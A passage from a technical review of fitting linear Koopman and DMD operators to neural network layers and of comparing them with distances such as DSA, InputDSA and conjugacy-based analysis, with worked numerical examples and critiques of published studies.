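| Distance between neighbouring layers' eigenvalues, as a multiple of the yardstick | 3.2 | 12.0 | 6.1 |
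| Extra error of the pooled operator on held-out steps | 39% | 22% | 16% |

The pooled operator was moderately less accurate, but the layers clearly had different eigenvalues. This favours fitting one operator per layer, which also shows where in the network two conditions differ. However, each operator then has only one pair of states per prompt and token position to learn from, and its eigenvalues describe only that layer. Multiplying the operators gives the effect of several layers, as with Jacobians.

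For image models, by contrast, some evidence suggests that it is reasonable for neighbouring layers to share one rule. Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Block Recurrent Dynamics in Vision Transformers* that a few distinct blocks, each applied several times in a row, can closely reproduce the computation of a trained vision transformer, a network that treats patches of an image as tokens. However, the blocks are nonlinear and a model needs more than one of them, so this doesn't show that one matrix would suffice.

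Jacobs and colleagues also fitted a single linear map along the whole depth, separately for the token that summarizes the image, the average of the image patches, and the average of a few extra tokens called registers. They first scaled every state to length 1, which prevents a bias towards late layers, since least squares gives more weight to longer states. In GPT-2 small, the length of the states grew by a factor of 4.3 over the layers that Dhor and Chen analysed, so without rescaling, a 10% error at the end counts about 18 times as much as a 10% error at the start. The same bias may contribute to Kayal and Dashti's poor results for the first few layers.

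### Rank and regularization

The rank r sets how many directions the operator can use. If we keep only the first direction in the hand-worked example, Ã is the single number 1, and the growth and rotation are lost. A low rank keeps the directions in which the states are largest, which may not be the ones that matter for the output. In Gurnee and colleagues' experiments, swapping concepts along directions that explained little of the variance still changed the model's answers.

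Regularization penalizes large entries in A, which stabilizes the fit when data are scarce. Ridge regression, the most common version, adds γ times the sum of the squared entries to the squared error. With γ = 3, the fitted matrix in the example has rows (0.8, −0.25) and (0.4, 0.5), and its eigenvalues are 0.65 ± 0.28i. Their magnitude is 0.71, so the original growth of 12% per step becomes shrinkage of 29% per step.

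This happens because the penalty shrinks A towards the zero matrix, which represents a layer that erases its input. For a residual network, it makes more sense to fit the update Y − X and shrink the fitted matrix towards zero, which moves A towards the identity. In the example, the same γ then gives eigenvalues of 1 ± 0.32i, with magnitude 1.05. The same γ affects two conditions differently if they have different amounts of data or states of different lengths, so regularization alone can create a difference between them.

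*CAST* (Fu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) estimates one matrix per layer by least squares and analyses its singular values. The paper applies this method to GPT-2, Llama 3.2 1B, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, and RoBERTa, an encoder that reads text in both directions, using 2,000 text sequences from Wikipedia. It defines effective rank as the number of singular values above a set fraction of the largest one, rather than by their entropy. In GPT-2, which has 768-dimensional hidden states, the effective rank was 740 at layer 1, fell to 323 at layer 3 and rose to 756 at layer 11.

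Fu and colleagues interpret this pattern as compression followed by expansion. They found versions of it in the three models that predict the next token, but not in RoBERTa. However, the effective rank depends heavily on the settings. For layer 3 of GPT-2, it ranged from 64 to 507 as they changed the threshold from a tenth to a hundred-millionth of the largest singular value. This threshold test used 500 samples, and at the default setting the average over GPT-2's layers was 392, compared with 561 in the main analysis.

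The method of estimation mattered too:

| Estimator | Reconstruction error | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares (pseudoinverse) | 0.0007 | 43.9 |
| Ridge regression | 0.0011 | 86.8 |
| Elastic net | 0.0011 | 52.5 |
| Truncated singular value decomposition | 0.4365 | 39.6 |

Ridge regression had almost as small an error as least squares but roughly doubled the effective rank. Fu and colleagues chose least squares because it had the smallest error and, they argue, did not inflate the rank. But they do not report errors on held-out text or an identity baseline, so the small error is weak evidence that the estimated rank is a property of the layer.

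Their measure of nonlinearity is also hard to interpret. They define it as the length of the prediction error divided by the length of the output, yet the values for GPT-2 run from 8.9 to 38.4. If these are percentages, the unexplained share of the output's squared length rises from under 1% in an early layer to about 15% in the last. Their labels for GPT-2's layers, such as "Syntax Analysis" and "Semantic Core", come from earlier literature, not from the matrices.

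### Nonlinear observables

Extended DMD applies the same algorithm to a longer list of observables, such as the coordinates and their squares. A fit could recover the exact matrix in the example with y² this way. For real hidden states, the list quickly becomes too long. A state with 2,048 coordinates has about 2.1 million squares and products of pairs.

Kernel DMD avoids writing out the list of observables by using only a similarity score for each pair of states. Kayal and Dashti tried it on five subjects with a Gaussian kernel, in which similarity falls off with the distance between states. The best of ten settings had an error of 0.64, compared with 0.190 for plain linear DMD. The widest kernel, with no rescaling of the data, had an error of 11.83, while predicting zero every time gives an error of 1. Kayal and Dashti therefore used linear DMD. The result counts against Gaussian kernels,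 but a better choice of observables might still beat the linear fit.

Fu and colleagues got lower errors with random features that approximate a kernel than with their linear fit. This does not conflict with Kayal and Dashti's result, because Fu and colleagues measured those errors on the features, while Kayal and Dashti measured theirs on the hidden states. The effective rank of the random-feature fits mostly reflected the number of features, growing from 49 with 50 features to 4,725 with 10,000.

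One well-chosen observable can be easier to interpret than thousands of generic ones. When Dhor and Chen added the logarithm of the hidden state's norm to their observables, the fitted operators gained a real eigenvalue that roughly matched the growth they measured directly. The eigenvalues were 1.137, 1.107 and 1.291 in the three models, and the measured growth was 1.111, 1.077 and 1.326.

A neural network can also learn the observables. In *Koopman Autoencoders Learn Neural Representation Dynamics*, Aswani and Jabari (2026) trained an encoder that turns a network's hidden states into new coordinates, a linear map that advances those coordinates, and a decoder that turns them back into hidden states. They added a term to the training objective that preserves the topology of the states, such as which clusters are connected. The resulting model reproduced how the original network gradually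 simplifies this topology. By editing the linear map, they could make the model forget a chosen class in two small tasks, classifying points in a yin-yang symbol and recognizing MNIST digits.

Learned encoders make comparisons harder because separate training runs can produce different observables. In the example with y², the observables y, y² and y³ have eigenvalues of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, so an encoder that learned y and another that learned y³ would give different decay rates for the same layer. A difference in eigenvalues between two conditions can therefore be interpreted only if both conditions use the same encoder.

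### Other tokens as an input to the system

A map fitted only to a token's own previous state leaves out what attention adds from other tokens. Suppose the next state is x + u, where x is the token's previous state and u is what attention adds. A fit that ignores u will give a factor of about 1.5 for the task prompts if u is about half of x there, and a factor of 1 for the control prompts if u is unrelated to x there. The two conditions then seem to have different dynamics, although the layer adds u to x in both.

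DMD with control handles this by fitting two matrices at once, so that the next state is approximately Ax + Bu. Unless u is exactly proportional to x, the fit gives A = 1 and B = 1 in both conditions. Dhor and Chen take u to be the output of the layer's attention at the token under study. B then captures attention's contribution, while A describes the rest of the layer, mainly the feed-forward network.

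Treating u as an outside input is a modeling choice, because attention computes u partly from the token's own state. Overall, the state's observables explained only 8% to 22% of the variation in u, but the strongest correlation between a combination of the observables and a combination of u's coordinates was between 0.82 and 0.96 in the three models.

As a check, Dhor and Chen also removed from u the part that the state could predict, which assigns that part to A. In the example, this would return A to 1.5 for the task prompts. In the real models, it changed the eigenvalues by 5 to 9 times as much as they differed between two halves of the same data. The original A describes how the state evolves with attention's output held fixed, while the A from this check describes how the state evolves when attention's output follows it. A comparison of conditions has to use the same version of A for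 both.

### Replacing layers of a trained network

A direct test of a fitted operator is to put its predictions into the network and see whether the network still works. Aswani, Jabari and Shafique (2024) did this in *Representing Neural Network Layers as Linear Operations via Koopman Operator Theory* with two small perceptrons, networks of fully connected layers that set negative values to zero. One classified points in the yin-yang symbol and the other MNIST digits.

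A single layer provides only one step per input, which they considered too little data for DMD. They therefore inserted ten extra layers before the layer they wanted to replace, and trained only these so that the network's output stayed almost the same. Each input then produced a sequence of 12 states. They fitted one operator to these sequences, using up to ten consecutive states together as its input (a technique called delay embedding), and substituted its prediction for the original layer's output. The table gives the accuracy in per cent:

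| | Original network | First hidden layer replaced | Second replaced | Third replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin-yang | 98.4 | 91.3 | 75.8 | 97.3 |
| MNIST | 97.2 | 92.0 | 94.8 | 95.8 |

Aswani and colleagues suggest that the drop in accuracy shows how complex each layer's transformation is, but acknowledge that poor settings may explain it. The number of past states greatly affected accuracy. With only one past state, accuracy on MNIST was 66.7% for the first hidden layer and 28.2% for the third.

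The past states came from the ten inserted layers, which are nonlinear, so the linear operator did not replace the original layer by itself. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the layer is linear in suitable coordinates. A useful control would have been an ordinary least-squares fit from the layer's input to its output, without any inserted layers. The main text and the appendix also give different widths for the MNIST network's layers, which makes the experiment harder to repeat. The abstract of the version that Aswani and colleagues published in 2026 gives the same best accuracies.

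Aswani and Jabari have since applied DMD along the depth of vision transformers. According to Kayal and Dashti, the 2026 study tested whether a low-rank linear operator can approximate successive blocks, with the aim of making the model smaller. The natural baseline is to delete the blocks, which in a residual network is the same as replacing them with the identity. Kayal and Dashti cite earlier findings that many layers of language models can be removed with little loss. Therefore, unless accuracy is clearly lower after deletion, high accuracy with the operator is not evidence that it approximates the blocks.

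### Predicting failed training runs

Kim and colleagues used DMD to predict, before training starts, whether a transformer's training will diverge. They counted a run as diverged if its loss exceeded 50 or the norm of its gradient exceeded 500 at any step. They passed a batch of inputs through the randomly initialized network once and fitted a separate operator to each layer.

Before fitting, they whitened the states, rescaling them to have equal variance in every direction. Applying the same rescaling before and after a layer leaves the eigenvalues of a full linear fit unchanged but changes the singular values. They also checked how well each eigenvalue described the data and removed those with a relative error above 0.1.

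Kim and colleagues' main score is the near-unit mass, the fraction of eigenvalues with magnitude between 0.90 and 1.05. It predicted divergence with an AUROC of 0.995, meaning that a randomly chosen run that diverged had a higher score than a randomly chosen stable run 99.5% of the time. They attribute this to weak damping. When eigenvalues are close to 1, disturbances die out slowly from layer to layer, which is risky at high learning rates. They also added a training penalty that moved eigenvalues out of the risky range. In networks without normalization and with high learning rates, the penalty reduced the share of runs that diverged from 66.7% to 12.5%.

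The intervention supports some link between the eigenvalues and stability. But the explanation can't be complete, because a residual layer with a very small correction has eigenvalues close to 1 whatever the correction does. ReZero starts with every correction at zero, so all the eigenvalues are exactly 1, the highest possible risk score, even though the method is meant to make deep networks easier and more stable to train. Kim and colleagues discuss this kind of initialization separately.

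The range they call near-unit is also wide for a deep network. A direction scaled by 0.90 at each of 32 layers ends up at 3% of its original size, and one scaled by 1.05 ends up almost five times as large. Their results show that the eigenvalues of layer-by-layer fits can predict how a network will behave. But these results come from comparing different networks before training, so they do not show whether such eigenvalues can also distinguish two kinds of input to one trained network.

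### Whether the decomposition is unique

Dhor and Chen's main concern is whether an analysis finds a property of the model or an artefact of the method. Their example is sparse autoencoders, which break hidden states down into a large dictionary of features, but can give substantially different features for the same model when trained with a different random seed. They argue that Koopman eigenvalues don't have this problem.

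They prove that exactly one matrix A describes the average evolution of the chosen observables if the observables are linearly independent, span an invariant space, and are uncorrelated with the attention outputs u. Writing the same observables in different coordinates changes the entries of A but not its eigenvalues. If u also varies in every direction, the error in the estimated eigenvalues shrinks in proportion to 1/√M, where M is the number of samples. Identifying individual modes, but not eigenvalues, also requires that the eigenvalues all be some distance apart.

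This uniqueness holds only after the researcher has chosen the observables. In the example with y², the observables x, y and y² span one invariant space, and y, y² and y³ span another with different eigenvalues. Both sets of eigenvalues are correct and unique in the sense of the theorem. The eigenvalues depend on both the layer and the chosen space, so the proof does not establish that they are an intrinsic fingerprint of the model.

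Real models also violate the assumptions. Dhor and Chen build their observables from the model's principal directions and random nonlinear features, and they state that these observables are only approximately invariant. They extend the theory to approximate invariance by adding error terms to the bounds. The correlations of 0.82 to 0.96 with attention's output also violate the requirement of zero correlation.

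In experiments with 100,000 to a million samples, the eigenvalues converged in all three models. In Qwen3-8B-Base, the error shrank with the number of samples M as M^(−0.506 ± 0.031), which agrees with the predicted exponent of −0.5. This shows that the eigenvalues are stable given enough data and a fixed choice of observables, but it doesn't test whether another choice would give the same eigenvalues.

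The modes were less useful than the stability of the eigenvalues might suggest. On a task where the model has to name the person who receives something, Dhor and Chen tested how well Koopman modes predicted the effect of removing parts of the model. The modes did better than random directions but worse than principal components, the directions in which the states vary most.

They also prove that the two sets of directions cannot coincide if A is non-normal, because principal components are always orthogonal and the eigenvectors of a non-normal matrix are not. The operators they measured were far from normal. A researcher who reduces the data to a few principal components before running DMD may therefore discard parts of some modes, and has to check that the results are stable when r changes.

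Dhor and Chen also used a test for matching eigenvalues to compare two copies of one architecture that differed only in random seed, and the test classified them as different. Dhor and Chen conclude that the eigenvalues identify a model but do not explain it. Matching eigenvalues would not prove that two conditions share a computation either, since the clockwise and anticlockwise rotations in the earlier example had the same eigenvalues.

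## Distances between two fitted operators

Fitting one operator to the task condition and another to the control condition gives two matrices, A₁ and A₂. Researchers summarize the difference between them with one of several distances, which often give conflicting results because each ignores different information. Two random halves of the same condition also give slightly different matrices, so the distance between A₁ and A₂ is evidence of a difference between conditions only if it exceeds the distances between matrices from the same condition.

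### The norm of the difference

The simplest distance subtracts one matrix from the other, squares the entries, adds them up and takes the square root:

‖A₁ − A₂‖ = √(Σ (A₁ − A₂)ᵢⱼ²)

The matrix diag(2, 1) doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged, and diag(1, 2) does the reverse. Their difference has 1 and −1 on the diagonal, so the Frobenius distance between them is √2, or about 1.41.

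The Frobenius distance between two fitted matrices is zero only if they are identical, but the comparison requires both to use the same coordinates. DMD usually reduces the hidden states to the few directions in which they vary most. Suppose the layer applies diag(2, 1) in both conditions, but the task states vary most along the first axis and the control states along the second. If DMD chooses directions separately for each condition and orders them by variation, it fits diag(2, 1) for the task and diag(1, 2) for the control. The distance is then 1.41, even though the layer applies the same matrix in both conditions. Using one set of directions computed from the pooled states of both conditions avoids this.

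The norm also does not depend on where the states lie. If A₁ − A₂ is diag(0.1, 1), nearly all of the distance comes from the second coordinate. But for a typical state of (10, 0.1), the two operators' predictions differ by 1 in the first coordinate and only 0.1 in the second. Averaging the squared length of (A₁ − A₂)h over the recorded states h measures how much the predictions differ on those states.

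### Distances between sets of eigenvalues

A second distance pairs each eigenvalue λ of A₁ with an eigenvalue μ of A₂ and chooses the pairing π with the smallest total:

min over π of √(Σ |λᵢ − μ_π(i)|²)

*InputDSA* (Huang, Ostrow and colleagues, 2026) credits Redman and colleagues with introducing the distance between two operators' eigenvalues as a measure of dynamical similarity. Changing coordinates, even to skewed ones, doesn't affect this distance because the eigenvalues stay the same. However, the distance ignores eigenvectors, so it is zero between diag(2, 1) and diag(1, 2), which both have the eigenvalues 2 and 1.

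Comparing eigenvalues can also exaggerate the difference between two operators. The matrix with rows (0.5, 100) and (0, 0.5) has 0.5 as its only eigenvalue. Changing the zero to 0.0001 moves the eigenvalues to 0.4 and 0.6. Only strongly non-normal matrices are this sensitive, but Dhor and Chen found that the operators they fitted to language models were far from normal.

### Principal angles between leading modes

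A third approach compares the directions of the modes. Each operator's K leading modes span a subspace, and the principal angles measure how far apart two such subspaces are. If the columns of Q₁ and Q₂ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces, the cosines of the principal angles θ₁ to θ_K are the singular values of Q₁*Q₂, where * is the conjugate transpose. Kayal and Dashti combine the angles into one distance:

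d = √(θ₁² + … + θ_K²)

The distance compares the K = 50 leading modes out of 100 in each operator, so its largest possible value is √50 · π/2, or about 11.1. The leading modes are those with the highest energy, which is the norm of the mode times the norm of the vector of its coefficients over all prompts and layers.

The distance based on angles between mode subspaces ignores the eigenvalues once the modes have been ranked. Rotations by 30 and 60 degrees have different eigenvalues but the same modes, so the angles between their subspaces are zero. The ranking can also be unstable. If we rank modes by the size of their eigenvalues, the leading modes of diag(2, 1) and diag(1, 2) are 90 degrees apart, but so are those of diag(1.01, 1) and diag(1, 1.01), which are almost the same matrix. A comparison is more reliable if the last mode kept has a clearly larger eigenvalue, in absolute value, than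 the first one left out.

If K equals the rank of the operator, the subspace contains every mode and is the set of states the operator can output, so it no longer depends on the eigendecomposition. In Kayal and Dashti's tests on school and university subjects, 72% of subjects had a nearest neighbour from the same broad category both with K = 50 and with all 100 modes, so that result doesn't depend on selecting the leading modes.

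### Dynamical similarity analysis, step by step

Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Geometry*, developed dynamical similarity analysis (DSA) to compare networks that have no coordinates in common. Two networks can carry out the same computation with different numbers of neurons, and even if the numbers match, the first neuron of one has no special connection to the first neuron of the other. DSA has three steps:

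1. Delay embedding: replace each state with a window of several successive states, stacked into one long vector.
2. Linear fit: reduce the windows to r directions, rescale these to equal variance, and fit an r-by-r matrix that predicts the next window from the present one.
3. Alignment: find the change of coordinates C that brings the two matrices closest together, and report the distance that remains:

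d(A₁, A₂) = min over orthogonal C of ‖A₁ − C A₂ C⁻¹‖

A point moving around a circle by 30 degrees per step shows what the first step achieves. If we record only its horizontal position x, a value of 0.5 doesn't tell us whether x is rising or falling. Two successive values do, and they also predict the next one exactly:

x(t+1) = 1.73 x(t) − x(t−1)

The matrix that advances the pair (x(t), x(t−1)) has rows (1.73, −1) and (1, 0). Its eigenvalues are 0.87 ± 0.50i, the same as those of the full rotation, although we recorded only one of the two coordinates. Because the two values in each pair are correlated, the matrix becomes a rotation, by 30 degrees, only after we rescale the windows to equal variance in every direction, as in the second step.

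In the third step, C can be any rotation or reflection. It appears twice because C⁻¹ converts a state into the second system's coordinates, A₂ advances it, and C converts the result back. No general formula gives the best C, so Ostrow and colleagues searched for it by gradient descent, which levelled off after about 200 steps. The search can stop at a C that is only locally best, in which case the reported distance is too large.

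The table applies the four distances to small matrices from earlier examples. The last column uses only the alignment step:

| Pair of matrices | Norm of the difference | Eigenvalue distance | Angle between leading modes | Distance after alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| diag(2, 1) and diag(1, 2) | 1.41 | 0 | 90° | 0 |
| Rotations by 30° and 60° | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0° | 0.73 |
| Rotations by 30° in opposite directions | 1.41 | 0 | 0° | 0 |
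| Rows (0.5, 2), (0, 0.4) and diag(0.5, 0.4) | 2.00 | 0 | 0° | 1.95 |

Unlike the diagonal matrix, the non-normal matrix in the last row produces temporary growth. Alignment preserves this difference, but the eigenvalue distance does not capture it. For symmetric matrices, the two distances always agree.

### Systems that geometric measures confuse

Ostrow and colleagues tested DSA on recurrent neural networks (RNNs), which update a hidden state by applying the same weights at every time step. They compared DSA with Procrustes analysis, a geometric measure of how much the shapes of two sets of trajectories differ. Procrustes analysis rotates and reflects one set to fit the other as closely as possible, then measures the remaining gap.

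One test compared networks with two stable states, a line of stable states, or a single stable state, all of which made a decision by accumulating noisy evidence. The researchers chose the inputs so that the average trajectories of all three kinds were indistinguishable. With 100 networks of each kind, a linear classifier could identify the kind almost perfectly from the DSA distances, but Procrustes analysis could not easily separate them.

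DSA could distinguish the networks because their trajectories were noisy. When a random disturbance pushes the state off course, the state returns in one kind of network, stays where it was pushed in another, and moves further away in a third. DSA used the individual noisy trajectories, while Procrustes analysis used only the averages. Part of DSA's advantage may therefore come from the extra data, since a geometric measure of how widely the individual trajectories scatter might also have distinguished the networks.

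Other tests checked for the opposite error, in which geometry makes equivalent systems look different. Ostrow and colleagues trained 240 RNNs of several architectures to remember the last pulse, +1 or −1, on each of three channels. According to earlier work, all such networks solve the task with eight stable states arranged like the corners of a cube. Procrustes distances revealed a network's architecture, but DSA distances were close to zero, and a classifier that used them identified the architecture little better than chance.

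They also studied a network with a ring of stable states, a standard model of how the brain tracks head direction. Deforming the ring changed the Procrustes distance, while the DSA distance stayed between 0.05 and 0.12 on a scale from 0 to π. They then compared a line of stable states with versions whose ends were progressively closer to joining. The DSA distance stayed near zero until the ring was almost closed, then jumped to nearly π/2.

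Ostrow and colleagues tested DSA on two networks that produced sine waves and found that it needed both of its first two steps, the delay embedding and the linear fit. When they left out either one, the networks no longer scored as similar.

### Swapping the axes

The aligned distance between diag(2, 1) and diag(1, 2) is zero because a quarter turn swaps the axes. If the matrices come from two separately trained networks, zero is the right answer, because both networks double one direction and leave the other unchanged, and the numbering of the directions is arbitrary.

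If both matrices come from the same network, the numbering of the coordinates isn't arbitrary, because later layers respond differently to the two directions. In the earlier example about pears, suppose later layers turn the first coordinate into the score for "37" and the second into the score for "14". A layer that applies diag(2, 1) to the addition prompts and diag(1, 2) to the copying prompts then pushes the model towards a different answer in each case. The aligned distance between these two matrices is zero, so it misses the difference the researcher wants to find.

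Comparing different networks requires alignment, but alignment discards information when comparing one network across two conditions. For that comparison, the unaligned norm is the better main measure, as long as both operators use the same directions and the same rescaling. DSA's usual second step violates this requirement if each condition is rescaled by its own variance.

The aligned distance can still be useful alongside the unaligned distance. It can never be the larger of the two, since leaving the coordinates unchanged is one of the options. In the swapped-axes example, the drop from 1.41 to 0 shows that the layer does the same kind of thing in both conditions but in different directions. With large matrices, some drop is likely even for unrelated operators, because the search can adjust many independent rotation angles (4,950 for r = 100).

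### Recurrent networks trained on combined tasks

The best example of DSA applied across tasks comes from Guilhot, Wójcik and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Similarity Analysis Can Identify Compositional Dynamics Developing in RNNs*. Their tasks required a network to compare two stimuli, sometimes after a delay, and choose the stronger or the weaker one. Earlier research had found that an RNN learns a combined task by combining the dynamics it uses for the separate parts. They therefore predicted that networks trained on more of the parts would be more similar to a network trained freely on the combined task.

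The researchers trained 72 RNNs with different settings under each of several training schedules. They pretrained some networks on all parts of the combined task and others on only some parts, and left a further group untrained. In most of the pretrained groups, they then froze all weights except the input weights, so each network had to solve the combined task with the dynamics it already had. They compared each network with the freely trained one with the same settings.

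DSA put the groups in the predicted order, with the untrained networks furthest away, then the partly pretrained ones, then the fully pretrained ones. Two geometric measures, Procrustes analysis and centered kernel alignment (CKA), did not. Networks with a larger DSA distance between them also tended to differ more in accuracy, but this relationship explained only 12% of the variation. DSA did not distinguish between different amounts of partial overlap in training.

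In simpler tests on simulated systems with added noise, DSA's advantage was small. When the underlying systems were the same, its distance stayed further from zero than the distances from the other two measures. Guilhot and colleagues suggest that DSA's distance may need rescaling before anyone can interpret ratios of distances.

All these comparisons are between different networks, so alignment was necessary. The study shows that DSA can detect what a network was trained on, but it doesn't test whether DSA can detect when one trained network switches between two computations.

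### Separating inputs from internal dynamics

DSA models each system as if it received no input. If two identical networks receive different inputs, the fitted matrices include the effects of those inputs, so the networks look different. InputDSA, by Huang and colleagues, instead fits a state matrix A and an input matrix B to each system, as DMD with control does.

The product AⁱB describes how an input affects the state i steps after it arrives. InputDSA finds the single change of coordinates that best matches these delayed effects:

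min over orthogonal C of Σᵢ ‖C A₁ⁱB₁ − A₂ⁱB₂‖²

This problem can be solved directly, without gradient search. The best C then gives one distance for the internal dynamics, ‖CA₁C⁻¹ − A₂‖, and another for the effect of the input, ‖CB₁ − B₂‖.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on simulated networks built from two choices of internal dynamics and two choices of input weights, giving four combinations. Each network had 20 coordinates, but the analysis saw only two of them, over 5,000 time points. The table shows how well the distances grouped the networks in one example. A score of 1 means perfectly separated groups:

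| Fitting method | Grouping by internal dynamics | Grouping by input weights |
|---|---|---|
| DMD, no inputs | 0.60 | – |
| DMD with control | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| Subspace DMD with control | 0.94 | 0.83 |

Ordinary DMD with control handled the inputs poorly because part of each input first affected unrecorded coordinates and only later reached the recorded ones. The subspace version corrects for this by including past states and inputs in the fit.

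Huang and colleagues used InputDSA to identify a change from dynamics driven by incoming evidence to dynamics driven internally in brain recordings from rats making decisions. This is closer to comparing two conditions of one system than most uses of DSA are. They also applied it to RNNs trained by reinforcement learning, and found that successful networks were more similar to one another than unsuccessful ones were. *Analyzing the Dynamics of WSBM-based Echo State Networks using InputDSA* (2026) applies the same distances to networks with fixed recurrent weights, where the input consists of the current observation and the previous action and reward.

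In a transformer, attention's output can be treated as the input, as in Dhor and Chen's fits. With this choice, both InputDSA distances are zero in the earlier example, where ignoring attention made the same layer look different in the two conditions.

### Faster comparisons

Ostrow and colleagues report that one DSA comparison takes between 30 seconds and a few minutes on a GPU. Comparing every pair of Kayal and Dashti's 57 subjects would require 1,596 comparisons, which would take at least 13 hours. Repeating this for each of 32 layers would take more than two weeks, not counting any repetitions to estimate the noise floor.

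*Fast dynamical similarity analysis* (Behrad, Ostrow and colleagues, 2025) keeps the same distance but speeds up the search for C. The original method restores C to an exact rotation or reflection after every step. fastDSA offers three alternatives, the simplest of which allows small departures from an exact rotation or reflection and penalizes them. In all the paper's tests, fastDSA was faster than earlier dynamical measures and more accurate than geometric ones.

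FastDSA also chooses the rank automatically, by discarding singular values below a threshold based on their median. In a simulation where a three-coordinate system was mapped to 128 recorded coordinates, it found the correct rank of 3 under moderate noise. When the ranks chosen for two systems differ, it uses the larger one for both. The theory behind the threshold assumes equal, independent noise in every direction. Variation between prompts in a language model does not fit this assumption, so a researcher would still need to check that the distance is stable when the rank changes.

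### Whether alignment tests for the same computation

Supporters of DSA justify alignment by appeal to topological conjugacy. Two systems f and g are conjugate if there is a one-to-one relabelling h of their states such that running f and then relabelling gives the same result as relabelling and then running g:

h(f(x)) = g(h(x))

Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026) argue in *Beyond DSA* that the matrix aligning two Koopman operators has to come from a relabelling of states, which determines how every observable changes. DSA accepts any rotation or reflection instead, so it can match systems that differ and fail to match systems that are equivalent.

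DSA can match systems that are not conjugate. For example, suppose one system shifts an endless sequence of coin tosses by one place per step, and another does the same with throws of a three-sided die. Their full Koopman operators match perfectly under a suitable generalized rotation. But a shift leaves two sequences unchanged in the first system (all heads and all tails) and three in the second. Relabelling cannot change that number, so the systems are not conjugate.

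DSA can also give conjugate systems a nonzero distance, because most relabellings don't correspond to a rotation or reflection of the observables. Rescaling the recorded states to equal variance solves this for linear changes of coordinates, as in the example of the point on a circle, but not for nonlinear ones. Godara and colleagues took simple systems that shrink towards a fixed point and distorted their coordinates with a wavy but reversible function. Only the coordinates changed, so the true difference is zero, but DSA's distance, divided by the square root of the rank, rose to between 0.5 and 0.8.

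Their replacement, conjugacy-based similarity analysis (CSA), starts from a family of candidate relabellings. For each candidate, it calculates the matrix P that converts one system's observables into the other's, and then measures how far P is from aligning the operators:

d = min over candidates of ‖P A₁ − A₂ P‖ / ‖P‖

On the distorted systems, this distance never exceeded about 0.08. Another test used two different lists of observables to describe the same systems, which should have left the distances between systems unchanged. The correlation with the original distances was 0.977 for CSA and 0.671 for DSA.

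These results show that the criticism is correct, but they don't make CSA a general replacement. In every experiment, the family of candidates included the true relabelling. Nobody knows a suitable family for two language models with thousands of coordinates each, although Godara and colleagues suggest that invertible neural networks could provide one.

For two conditions of the same network, however, the natural relabelling maps each state to itself. If both operators also use the same r observables, P is the identity and the CSA distance becomes ‖A₁ − A₂‖ / √r, which is the unaligned norm up to a constant factor. The conjugacy argument therefore supports the conclusion from the swapped-axes example. Searching over other relabellings instead tests whether the two conditions use the same dynamics in different places.

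### From long time series to a few dozen layers

These methods assume a long series of states governed by one rule. *Bridging the Gaps Between Residual Learning, Recurrent Neural Networks and Visual Cortex* (2016) pointed out that a residual network meets this condition only if all its layers share the same weights. *Chaos in reason* (2026) studies recurrence and the divergence of nearby paths in language models, using the series of generated tokens rather than the layers.

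Delay embedding is the part of the method that transfers least well from time steps to layers. Ostrow and colleagues used between 4 and 100 delays, with 75 for the memory task. Guilhot and colleagues used 33 delays spaced six time steps apart, which covers almost 200 steps. A 32-layer network gives only 33 states per token, including the starting vector. A window of ten states leaves 23 pairs of successive windows, and each window mixes the effects of nine layers.

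Delays are also less necessary, since a researcher can record every coordinate of a token's hidden state. This record leaves out the other tokens, but including attention's output as an input accounts for them more directly than a window of earlier layers would.

Without delays, the researcher can fit one operator per layer and condition, using many prompts in place of many time steps. A forward pass normally has no random noise to perturb the state, so the variation has to come from differences between prompts. If all the prompts follow one template, the states may vary in only a few directions, and the fit then can't show how the layer acts on the other directions.

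Fitting each layer separately creates a new problem for alignment. Suppose two successive layers apply diag(2, 1) and diag(1, 2) in the task condition, but diag(2, 1) both times in the control condition. Over both layers, the task map doubles everything, while the control map multiplies one direction by 4 and leaves the other unchanged. If each layer gets its own C, both aligned distances are zero. Using the same C for all layers prevents this:

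min over orthogonal C of √(Σ_l ‖A₁(l) − C A₂(l) C⁻¹‖²)

In the example, the result is 1.41 whatever C is. Conjugacy would also be meaningless if the relabelling could change from one layer to the next. With invertible layers, we could start from any relabelling and choose each later one to make the equation hold, so any two networks of the same depth and width would count as equivalent. A single C makes sense in a transformer because all layers write to the same residual stream.

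InputDSA needs a similar change. The powers of A in its formula represent the same step applied repeatedly, so for a stack of layers they would have to be replaced by products of the different layers' matrices.

DSA also has an angular version, which measures the angle between A₁ and the aligned A₂ as if they were two long vectors, but it can make residual layers look too similar. Suppose each operator is the identity plus an update 0.3 times the identity's size, and the two updates are at right angles to each other and to the identity. The angle between the operators is then only 23 degrees, even before alignment. Subtracting the identity first gives 90 degrees. The ordinary version avoids this problem because the identity cancels in the difference.

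No published study appears to have applied DSA along the depth of a network. Ostrow and colleagues wrote in 2023 that it could be used on transformers, but their own study of feedforward networks followed changes over training. The closest work along depth is by Kayal and Dashti, who use principal angles to compare conditions within one network. They don't align the subspaces first, as they would have to if they were comparing different models.

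## Control conditions, null models and statistics

A network has the same weights in both task conditions, so a layer given the same hidden states for every token produces the same output in both. Apart from estimation error, operators fitted to the two conditions can therefore differ only because the hidden states lie in different regions, where the same layer acts differently, or because attention brings in different information from the other tokens.

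### One function, two fitted slopes

Suppose a layer doubles positive numbers and leaves all others unchanged, so f(x) = 2x for x above 0 and f(x) = x otherwise. The task states are −1 and 2, which the layer maps to −1 and 4. The control states are −2 and 1, which it maps to −2 and 2. The least-squares slope of a line through the origin is the sum of the products of input and output, divided by the sum of the squared inputs:

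- Task: (1 + 8) / (1 + 4) = 1.8
- Control: (4 + 2) / (4 + 1) = 1.2

The two slopes differ by a factor of 1.5, although the function never changed.

Some differences of this kind can reasonably be called different computation. A program with an if-statement runs different instructions on different inputs, although its text stays the same. A feed-forward network is similar, because the hidden state determines which units are active, and the active units determine how the layer acts on small changes. If the task states were 1 and 2 and the control states −1 and −2, the slope would be 2 in the task condition and 1 in the control condition, and it would be natural to say that the layer doubles its input in the task condition and copies it in the control.

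The argument against treating different fitted slopes as different computations is that the layer computes a single function, and the slopes differ only because they were fitted at different positions. The slope of any curved function changes with position. For example, the slope of x² is 2 at x = 1 and 4 at x = 2, but the computation is squaring in both cases.

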